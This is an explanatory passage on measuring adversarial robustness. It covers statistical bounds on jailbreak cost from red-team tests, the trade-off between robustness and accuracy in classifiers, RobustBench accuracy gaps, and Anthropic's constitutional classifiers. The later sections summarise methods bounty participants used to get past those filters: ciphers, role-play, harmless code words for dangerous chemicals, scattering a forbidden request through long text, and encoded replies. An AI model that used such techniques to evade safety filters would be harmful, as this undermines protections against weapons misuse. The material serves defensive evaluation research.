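Another approach compares the attacker's cost with the defender's. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) proposes the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic (TRASH), which relates how quickly a model trains to how long it survives under attack. TRASH is meant to help designers reject vulnerable models early, and Meyers later extended it to real-world costs.

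Suppose training a model costs $10,000 and breaking it costs $100. The ratio of attack cost to training cost is 0.01, so a defender who retrains after every successful attack pays 100 times as much per round as the attacker. Meyers found that attackers can often generate altered inputs in linear time, meaning the work grows only in proportion to the size of the task. This gives them a computational advantage.

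A low ratio is a good reason to look for a cheaper repair than retraining, but it doesn't show whether to stop hardening, because it omits the attacker's gain.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search can't give an average cost, but it can give a lower limit. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies

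(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 failures, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 0.3%. If each attempt costs *c*, the whole test costs B = *nc*, and the average attack cost is at least

*c*/*p* ≈ *cn*/3 = B/3.

A $30,000 random search that finds nothing supports a claimed attack cost of only about $10,000. Supporting a claim of $1 million would take a $3 million search. The same budget supports a higher claim if the defender can run attempts more cheaply than the attacker. If each attempt costs the defender a tenth as much, the $30,000 search supports a claim of $100,000.

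FAR.AI's $14,200 figure uses the same 95% limit. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least that an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. It is better read as a lower limit on the average cost, since a lucky attacker could succeed with the first candidate. It applies only to attackers who draw from the same pool of candidates.

Timm and colleagues also give the same limit, $14,200, for an attacker who screens candidates and for one who tests each in full. But by their formula, the screening attacker should pay much less, because a hopeless candidate takes 8 attempts instead of 103. If $14,200 is correct for full testing, the limit for screening would be about $1,100. The models would still be harder to break than the other two, but by a much smaller proven margin.

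### The evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a test result should change a defender's mind. For a given budget, a test's evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses, such as "this model is unsafe" and "this model is acceptably safe".

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts if it is unsafe and 0.5% if it is safe. The chance of seeing no harmful answer in 520 prompts is 0.99^520 for the unsafe model and 0.995^520 for the safe one. The first is about 0.07 times the second. A defender who began with even odds and saw no harmful answers should therefore lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 7%.

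If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean result lowers the probability only from 50% to about 44%, because even an unsafe model will often pass at such low rates. One harmful answer would be stronger evidence, raising the probability to about 61%. At the higher rates, one harmful answer in 520 favours the safer hypothesis, because an unsafe model would have given about five.

How large a test a defender needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a defender who starts with even odds that the model is safe needs a result that shifts those odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates how many prompts a test with no failures would need to do this, assuming that a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one. The test needs 915 prompts if the unsafe model fails 1% of the time, 9,204 if it fails 0.1% of the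 time, and 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time.

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. The table gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate produces no harmful answers.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
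| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep the chance of finding no failures below 5% when the true failure rate is 1%, but none is large enough when the rate is 0.1%. At $0.50 an attempt, a failure rate of 0.01% means that a success costs an attacker $5,000 on average. A model with that failure rate would pass a 520-prompt test without a failure about 95% of the time.

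The audit used only the size of each suite and assumed the failure rates, so it isn't a ranking of the suites' quality. One suite measures false refusals and another consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur also points out that a clean result is not evidence about prompts unlike those in the test, unless the defender has reason to think the model treats both kinds alike.

### What counts as one attempt

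The 3/*n* rule requires independent attempts, but test prompts often come in families of similar wording. A standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 attempts are worth about 294 independent ones. If none of them succeeds, the rule then puts *p* below about 1% instead of 0.3%, and supports an attack cost of about B/10 instead of B/3. Kaur treats using the corrected *n* in the rule as a rough approximation.

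Experts choose each attempt based on the previous ones, so Kaur counts their whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a system is robust. If experts would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, a failed campaign is nine times as likely against a strong system, so a defender who began with even odds should put the probability of weakness at 10%. If weak systems failed on 0.1% of benchmark prompts and strong ones on 0.05%, a system would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

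If the same experts would also break 85% of strong systems, their failure to break a system would lower the probability that it is weak only from 50% to 40%. A high success rate therefore isn't enough to make a red team's failure informative. The defender also needs to know how often the team breaks systems that are acceptably safe, and should check the team's success rate against a model with a known weakness. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report such a check.

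Expert hours are uncertain for the same reason. Suppose the AI Security Institute's seven-hour figure came from one campaign, and the experts had a constant chance of success per hour. The true average time could be anywhere from about 2 to 276 hours at 95% confidence. If the 10-minute and seven-hour figures came from one campaign each, the times for two equally robust systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. The safeguards probably did improve, but the factor of 40 is a rough estimate.

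### Why estimates go out of date

An estimate reflects the attackers and tools available when testers made it. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Any estimate based on the difficulty of finding such jailbreaks by hand then needed revision, even for models whose safeguards hadn't changed.

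Automation also makes skilled attacks cheaper. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave language models 70 challenges that involved attacking other AI systems. The best model solved 43, and the models took minutes on problems that usually take people hours or days. The effect now extends to ordinary hacking. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute had expected to withstand every model released in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. That price doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, because the target was a network rather than a learner, but a defender should expect replacing expert labor to become cheaper.

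Sharing attack tools can quickly lower an attacker's cost. The $58 cost of attacking Grok 4.5 assumes the attacker already has a toolkit like FAR.AI's. Most people don't, but the same cost would apply to everyone if somebody published one. Developers often block the exact wording of a public jailbreak, but FAR.AI's testers could still adapt the ideas behind it.

The cost can even fall during a single attack, because attackers learn from failed attempts. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1 in 100,000 and grows by 1% with each attempt. An attacker then has an even chance of succeeding within about 660 attempts, compared with about 69,000 if the chance stayed constant. A tester who made 1,000 attempts without learning from them would have a 99% chance of finding nothing, and would conclude that an attack takes at least 330 attempts on average. That conclusion is true, but a prediction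 of 100,000 attempts on average, based on the original success rate, would be badly wrong.

A defender can allow for these changes by giving each estimate an expiry date. Suppose an attack costs $14,200 today and the cost halves every six months. The cost will fall below $2,000 after about 17 months, so a defender who relies on it to deter attackers who stand to gain $2,000 should repeat the test well before then. Nobody has measured a reliable halving time for jailbreaks, so the defender should also repeat the test whenever a stronger attack or a cheaper tool appears.

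## Why does robustness reduce accuracy, and must it?

Adversarial training usually makes a learner less accurate on ordinary inputs, so users get worse results even when no one attacks. Whether the defender can avoid this loss depends on its cause. For some kinds of data, researchers have proved that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In other cases, much of the loss comes from problems the defender can fix, such as too few training examples.

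### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that the loss can be unavoidable. The argument uses a classification problem simple enough to analyse completely. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability and has two kinds of feature.

- **One strong feature.** It equals the correct class with probability *p* and the opposite class otherwise.
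- ***d* weak features.** Each is a random number from a normal distribution with variance 1. The mean is η (eta) for class +1 and −η for class −1.

In a spam filter, the strong feature might be a link to an online shop, which the spammer can't leave out. The weak features might be the other words in the email, each only slightly more common in one kind of mail than the other.

Suppose *p* is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. The sign of one weak feature gives the correct class 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely mostly on the weak features.

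Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. The attacker can move each weak feature 0.06 towards the wrong class, which changes its mean from 0.03 to −0.03 and reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

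Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do much better by combining the two. If its clean error is at most δ (delta, here an error rate), its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

*p*δ/(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.95, this limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

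The proof depends on what the classifier does when the strong feature points to one class and the weak features together point to the other. This happens for 5% of clean inputs, where the weak features are right, and for 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases because the altered weak features look exactly like unaltered ones from the other class.

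Suppose the classifier follows the strong feature in a share *q* of these conflicts. It then misclassifies 0.05*q* of clean inputs and correctly classifies 0.95*q* of attacked inputs, which is 19 times as many. To keep its clean error at 1%, it can follow the strong feature in only a fifth of the conflicts, so its robust accuracy is 19%. Contradicting both kinds of feature when they agree would cause 19 clean errors for every attacked input it got right.

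In the spam example, a legitimate newsletter with a shop link looks the same as a spam email disguised with ordinary words. The filter has to deliver both or block both, unless it chooses at random.

The crucial assumption is that the attacker can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. If the attacker's budget were only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still have a mean of 0.02, and the averaging classifier would be correct 97.7% of the time under attack. The result also requires the strong feature to be imperfect. A classifier built from the exact probabilities would face the same limit, so the result doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

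Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training simple classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier used even pixels weakly related to the digit, while the robust one ignored pixels whose relation to the digit fell below a certain strength. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This supports their explanation of how a loss of accuracy can arise, but doesn't prove that the loss is unavoidable for real images.

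### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate two ways a classifier can fail under attack. It may already misclassify the original input, or it may classify the input correctly but be close enough to changing its answer for the attacker to succeed. The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's answer changes, so

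robust error = clean error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

Zhang and colleagues used this split to design a training method called TRADES. Error counts are hard to minimise directly, so TRADES uses smooth substitutes for both kinds of error. It minimises

loss on clean inputs + (1/λ) × largest change in the answer within the budget.

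The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs, and the second rewards stable answers. A defender who wants more robustness lowers λ (lambda), which raises the second term's weight, 1/λ.

The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The errors are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures, for an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

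| Weight on stability (1/λ) | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points, probably because the task is easier.

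The equation holds for every classifier, including one with no errors of either kind, so it doesn't prove that reducing one error must increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which there is a trade-off. Suppose inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, the correct class switches every 0.1 units, and an attacker can move each point by up to 0.1. A classifier that labels every unmoved point correctly has no clean error, but the attacker can always make it wrong by pushing a point across the nearest border. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and the attacker can't increase its error.

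The attacker in this example moves points to places where the other class is correct. A classifier is arguably correct to change its answer there, so the robust error is partly due to the attacker's budget being too large for the problem.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

If images of different classes are far apart compared with the budget, an attacker can't turn one into the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in the image sets MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs of animals). The distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

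| Image set | Closest training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, images from different classes are at least three times the budget apart. Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and stays correct under any change smaller than *r*. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. It stays correct because a change smaller than *r* leaves the input less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from any other.

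They conclude that the loss of accuracy in image classification isn't inherent. In their view, Tsipras and colleagues' result depends on overlapping classes and a larger budget than ordinary image experiments use.

The measurements support this conclusion less strongly than they may seem to, because the theorem concerns every image that could occur, while the table covers only images in the four sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that very close images from different classes must be rare, since none appeared in the tests.

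But the same test would also find a wide separation in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, where no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from it, with 10,000 weak features each. Two examples with thousands of noisy features nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them, so every pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 60 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. A gap between classes in a sample therefore doesn't establish that a highly accurate and robust classifier exists.

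Human vision is probably better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers usually test robustness with image changes that people can't see, so the changes don't fool people. But Tsipras and colleagues note that machines outperform people on some image tests, perhaps because they use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust classifier can be accurate, but not that it can match the best clean accuracy.

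Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a learner may not be able to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) illustrates this with a family of problems for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm can learn to classify new clean inputs perfectly. But these facts don't guarantee that an algorithm can learn the robust classifier from examples.

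### Too few examples

Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that current networks can learn to classify their training images robustly but have trouble doing the same with new images. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack, but only 44% of the test images. Without an attack, it correctly classified nearly 100% of the training images and 84% of the test images, while a network trained in the standard way reached 94% on the test images.

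They tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, adding dropout to one version of TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The same version improved less on CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy was still more than 7 points below that of standard training. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout improved clean accuracy slightly but not robust accuracy.

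Raghunathan and colleagues explain how too little data can cause a loss of accuracy even when the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust, the model can represent it, and every added example has the correct label. They use linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results.

Suppose the true answer always equals feature A and feature B is irrelevant, so the correct weights are 1 for A and 0 for B. The original training data give no information about either feature, so the learner sets both weights to 0. Hardening then adds one correct example, in which both features and the answer equal 1. To fit it, the weights must add up to 1. Like many learning methods, this one is biased toward small weights, so it sets both to ½, the pair with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit.

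The weight on A is now closer to the truth, but the weight on B is further from it. If A and B are uncorrelated in ordinary inputs and their average squares are 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. The added example was correct, but the learner had too little information to tell which feature mattered. One more example with different values of A and B would determine both weights.

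Unlabelled data can help because they show how much each feature varies. Raghunathan and colleagues study robust self-training, a method other researchers had proposed.

1. Train a standard model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a robust model on both sets, penalising wrong answers on clean inputs and answers that change under attack.

The labels from the standard model keep the robust model close to it on ordinary inputs. In the regression example, the learner now puts little weight on B, because mistakes about B affect ordinary predictions ten times as much as mistakes about A. With weights of 10/11 on A and 1/11 on B, it still fits the added example, and its average error falls to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has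 a higher clean error than standard training, and its robust error is no higher than its clean error.

Neural networks benefit too, but they still lose some accuracy. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The last two methods also used 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
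| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images reduce the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 3.4, compared with standard training without them. But standard training also improves with the extra images, reaching 96.4%, and against this fairer baseline the loss is 4.6 points. The unlabelled images therefore remove about two-fifths of the original loss.

Whether robustness reduces accuracy also depends on the type of attack. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand small rotations and shifts of the image, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, even without unlabelled data. Ordinary photographs vary in these ways too, so learning to ignore such changes probably helps with clean images.

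It isn't clear that more labelled data would remove the rest of the loss. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between standard and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it once there were enough examples.

These findings may describe different stages of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Min and colleagues in which, for a weak attacker, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. For an attacker strong enough to change the correct answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data.

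### A loss that remains with unlimited data

Kumano proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) that the loss of accuracy can also persist in a linear transformer, a simplified version of the neural network behind most of today's language models that is easier to analyse. Kumano's model learns in context, meaning that it receives labelled examples of a new task in its input and classifies another input without changing its parameters.

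Kumano trained the model on many two-class tasks in which the features of each class follow a normal distribution. During training, an attacker altered the input to be classified but not the labelled examples. With unlimited tasks and unlimited examples per task, a sufficiently deep model reaches the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve. But its clean error is then higher than the lowest possible clean error, unless all the useful features have the same variance.

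The reason is in the weights. If feature *i* has mean μ*ᵢ* in one class, −μ*ᵢ* in the other, and variance *vᵢ*, and the features are independent, the best classifier for clean inputs gives it a weight of μ*ᵢ*/*vᵢ*. The best robust classifier uses

μ*ᵢ*/(*vᵢ* + τ),

where τ (tau) is zero without an attacker and increases with the budget. Adding τ makes a much bigger difference to a feature with a small variance, so the robust classifier relies less on precise features and more on those with widely separated means. If the variances are equal, τ shrinks every weight by the same proportion, which changes none of the answers.

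For example, suppose one feature has means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has means of ±0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The second is more useful on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move an input by a total distance of 0.6 can push that feature's mean past zero. The table applies Kumano's formulas to this case.

| Classifier | Weight on the second feature relative to the first | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
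|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 16 | 98.7% | 53% |
| Best under attack | 1.25 | 90.3% | 79% |

More data can't change these figures, because both classifiers already use the exact means and variances. The features that are best for clean accuracy are easy for the attacker to reverse, as in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Kumano shows that this can happen across a wide range of normal distributions.

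The result is consistent with Raghunathan and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that a perfect rule exists. Kumano's classes follow normal distributions, which have no limits, so the classes always overlap slightly and even the best classifier makes mistakes. The loss isn't a weakness of transformers, since any other learner that reached the lowest robust error would have the same clean error.

Kumano also tested transformers with standard attention on photographs. Adversarial training lowered average clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% on one image set and from 78.0% to 74.6% on another, while greatly improving robust accuracy. The second drop is smaller than the typical variation between runs. These tests used limited data, so they don't show whether clean accuracy on real images would still fall with unlimited examples.

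A shortage of examples can still add to the loss of accuracy. Kumano proves that, under certain conditions, the model needs only one labelled example to come close to the best clean accuracy, but needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of features to come equally close to the best robust accuracy. Four times as many features would therefore require about twice as many examples.

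### Which causes can a defender remove?

| Cause of the loss | What the defender can do | Can this remove the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The most accurate features are ones the attacker can reverse | Add information that is hard to fake | Only as far as such information exists |
| Too little data | Collect more examples, labelled or unlabelled | Often a large part |
| The model is too simple | Use a larger or better-suited model | Yes, if this is the only cause |
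| The training method generalises poorly | Use a better method | Partly, so far |
| The budget allows changes to the correct answer | Exclude those changes from the budget | Yes, for the changes excluded |

In Yang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the strongest version of TRADES they tried lowered clean accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5% in a smaller network, but accuracy stayed at about 99.5% in a larger one. More training can't make up for an unsuitable model. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model is so unstable that improving its clean accuracy makes it less accurate on altered inputs. But the network's simplicity is unlikely to explain most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, because it could already classify 93% of its training images correctly under attack.

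A defender can use similar comparisons to decide what to fix. If robust accuracy is low even on the training data, the model may be too small or the budget too large. If it is high on the training data but low on new inputs, more data or a better training method is more likely to help. Comparing a model trained on half the data with one trained on all of it gives a rough idea of whether collecting more is worthwhile, although a gap that grows at first may still shrink later.

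The defender can check the budget by showing people the altered inputs and asking for the correct answer. Tsipras and colleagues note that a large enough change can actually turn an image of one class into another, which makes training against it impossible. The defender should remove such changes from the budget. But if the budget also excludes changes that leave the correct answer the same, the learner will look more robust while remaining vulnerable to attackers who use them.

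If the most accurate features are ones the attacker can reverse, the defender needs better information. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, raising the reliability of the strong feature from 95% to 99% would let a classifier reach 99% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. A spam filter might get better information by checking whether the sender controls the address in the email. A chatbot may receive identical questions about a dangerous dose from a pharmacist and a poisoner. Training on the text alone cannot separate them, but verifying that the user is a pharmacist could.

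## How large is the accuracy loss in working systems?

Papers on robust image classifiers usually report clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but not what the same network would have scored without hardening. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies this figure for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The comparison covers four tests: two on CIFAR-10, one on CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), and one on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes).

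The table gives averages over all the robust models in each test. The gap is how many percentage points lower their clean accuracy is than an undefended model's.

| Test and attack budget | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to median undefended model | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
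| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel by 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, each pixel by 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

These averages include models that are several years out of date, and a defender would choose a better one. The most robust model in the first CIFAR-10 test has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best undefended model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the robust model loses 5.9 points and makes about 13 times as many errors on ordinary images (6.4% instead of 0.5%). The same comparison shows a loss of 12.2 points on ImageNet and 21 points on CIFAR-100.

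### Compared with what?

The accuracy gap between a hardened model and the best undefended model matters to someone choosing between finished products. The gap to an undefended network of the same design better measures the effect of hardening itself. On ImageNet, the gap to the best undefended model is about twice as large.

Part of the difference comes from training data. The best undefended ImageNet model, CoCa, was trained on an enormous collection of captioned images, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data. Bunzel also calculated the gaps using only undefended models labelled as having no extra data, but the best score stayed at 91.0%, probably because CoCa was mislabelled. Bunzel warns that these labels can be unreliable.

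Matching architectures is also imprecise, because nobody has published an undefended score for many of the networks. As a result, 94 of the 184 matches use a related network instead. For example, WideResNet-70-16, a popular design, is matched to the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. The most robust model in the second CIFAR-10 test uses the larger design and scores 95.51% on clean images. Its apparent gain of 0.17 points from hardening may be due to its size, since an undefended WideResNet-70-16 might well score higher than the smaller network.

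Bunzel's CIFAR-100 comparison seems to contain a mistake. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel reports as 20.21 points below its matched network. The matched network must have scored 95.34%, which is exactly the CIFAR-10 score of WideResNet-40-8. A similar undefended network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the loss measured against it would be 5.6 points.

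The average CIFAR-100 gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. Among networks with an exact match, the average gaps are 7.9 and 4.0 points for the two CIFAR-10 tests, 14.0 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. These are the best estimates of the accuracy lost to hardening itself, although the CIFAR-100 figure comes from only ten models. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the undefended scores from an older training recipe, so the loss may be larger for a defender who would otherwise use a newer one.

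The figures also cover little recent progress, because the newest model on RobustBench in July 2026 was from 2024. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, so newer methods may well lose less accuracy.

### Mixing two classifiers

MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues published in 2024, loses the least accuracy in the first CIFAR-10 test. Its clean accuracy is about 95.2%, 4.3 points below that of the best undefended model. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and needs no further training.

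Each classifier gives every class a probability, and the mixture takes a weighted average. Suppose the robust classifier has a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4. On a clean photograph of a cat, the robust classifier wrongly gives 50% to "dog" and only 40% to "cat". The ordinary classifier gives 99% to "cat" and 1% to "dog". The mixture gives "cat" 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 99% = 64%, so the ordinary classifier corrects the error.

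Suppose an attacker alters another photograph of a cat so that the ordinary classifier gives 99% to "dog" and 1% to "cat". If the robust classifier gives 90% to "cat" and 5% to "dog", the mixture still favours "cat", by 54% to 43%. But if the robust classifier gives only 60% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", the mixture favours "dog", by 58% to 36%.

The method therefore works best when the robust classifier has high confidence in its correct answers and low confidence in its mistakes. MixedNUTS rescales the two classifiers' scores before averaging them to exploit this difference. The defender must run two networks instead of one, and the combined classifier is less robust than the leading model.

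### Anthropic's first classifiers

Safeguards can make a language model less useful by causing false refusals, slowing replies and requiring more computing. The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that surround a language model. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it, so the user can start reading before the reply is finished. The second filter can also stop a reply partway.

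The filters are themselves language models. Anthropic trained them on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list for chemical weapons permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping to purify restricted ones.

The first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which made it useless for most purposes. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

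Sharma and colleagues then improved the training data, added many more examples of harmless content and adjusted the thresholds for blocking. With the prototype's constitution, the improved filters refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of the attacks from the bounty programme than the prototype had. Most of the prototype's refusals had therefore added no protection against those attacks. The comparison somewhat favours the improved filters, because the attackers had designed their attacks to beat the prototype.

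Anthropic publicised a still lower figure, an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, with 23.7% more computing. The filters tested covered only chemical weapons, and they lowered the success rate of artificially generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The increase amounts to about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the work, notes that it wasn't statistically significant.

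The thousands of hours of human testing were on a different system from the one with the 0.38-point increase, so it would be wrong to conclude that filters with such a small increase survived the bounty programme.

### What attackers broke

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model that had filters to block questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight such questions. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

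These attackers could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, an advantage most real attackers would lack. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the week, while the operator of a real service could have fixed them.

Willison (2025), a software developer, objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions still reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues' defence of that focus depends on how many steps an attacker has to get right. In their simple mathematical model, each step succeeds 95% of the time with help from an unprotected AI model, but about 77% of the time with the answers that the best attacker got past the prototype. Over 50 steps, the filters lower the chance of completing the process by a factor of about 36,000. Over five steps, the factor is less than three, so Willison's objection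 is strongest when an attacker needs only a few answers. The mathematical model also leaves out attackers' ability to notice and correct their mistakes.

Anthropic continued the attacks through a private bounty programme, which tested the filters on Claude Opus 4 from May 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through a long, apparently harmless text and have the model reassemble it. They could also make the model answer in a code that appeared harmless to a filter that checked only the reply.

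Such tricks also reduce the model's accuracy for the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. Because the second attack preserves much more of the model's ability, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that preserve even more.

### A cheaper second generation

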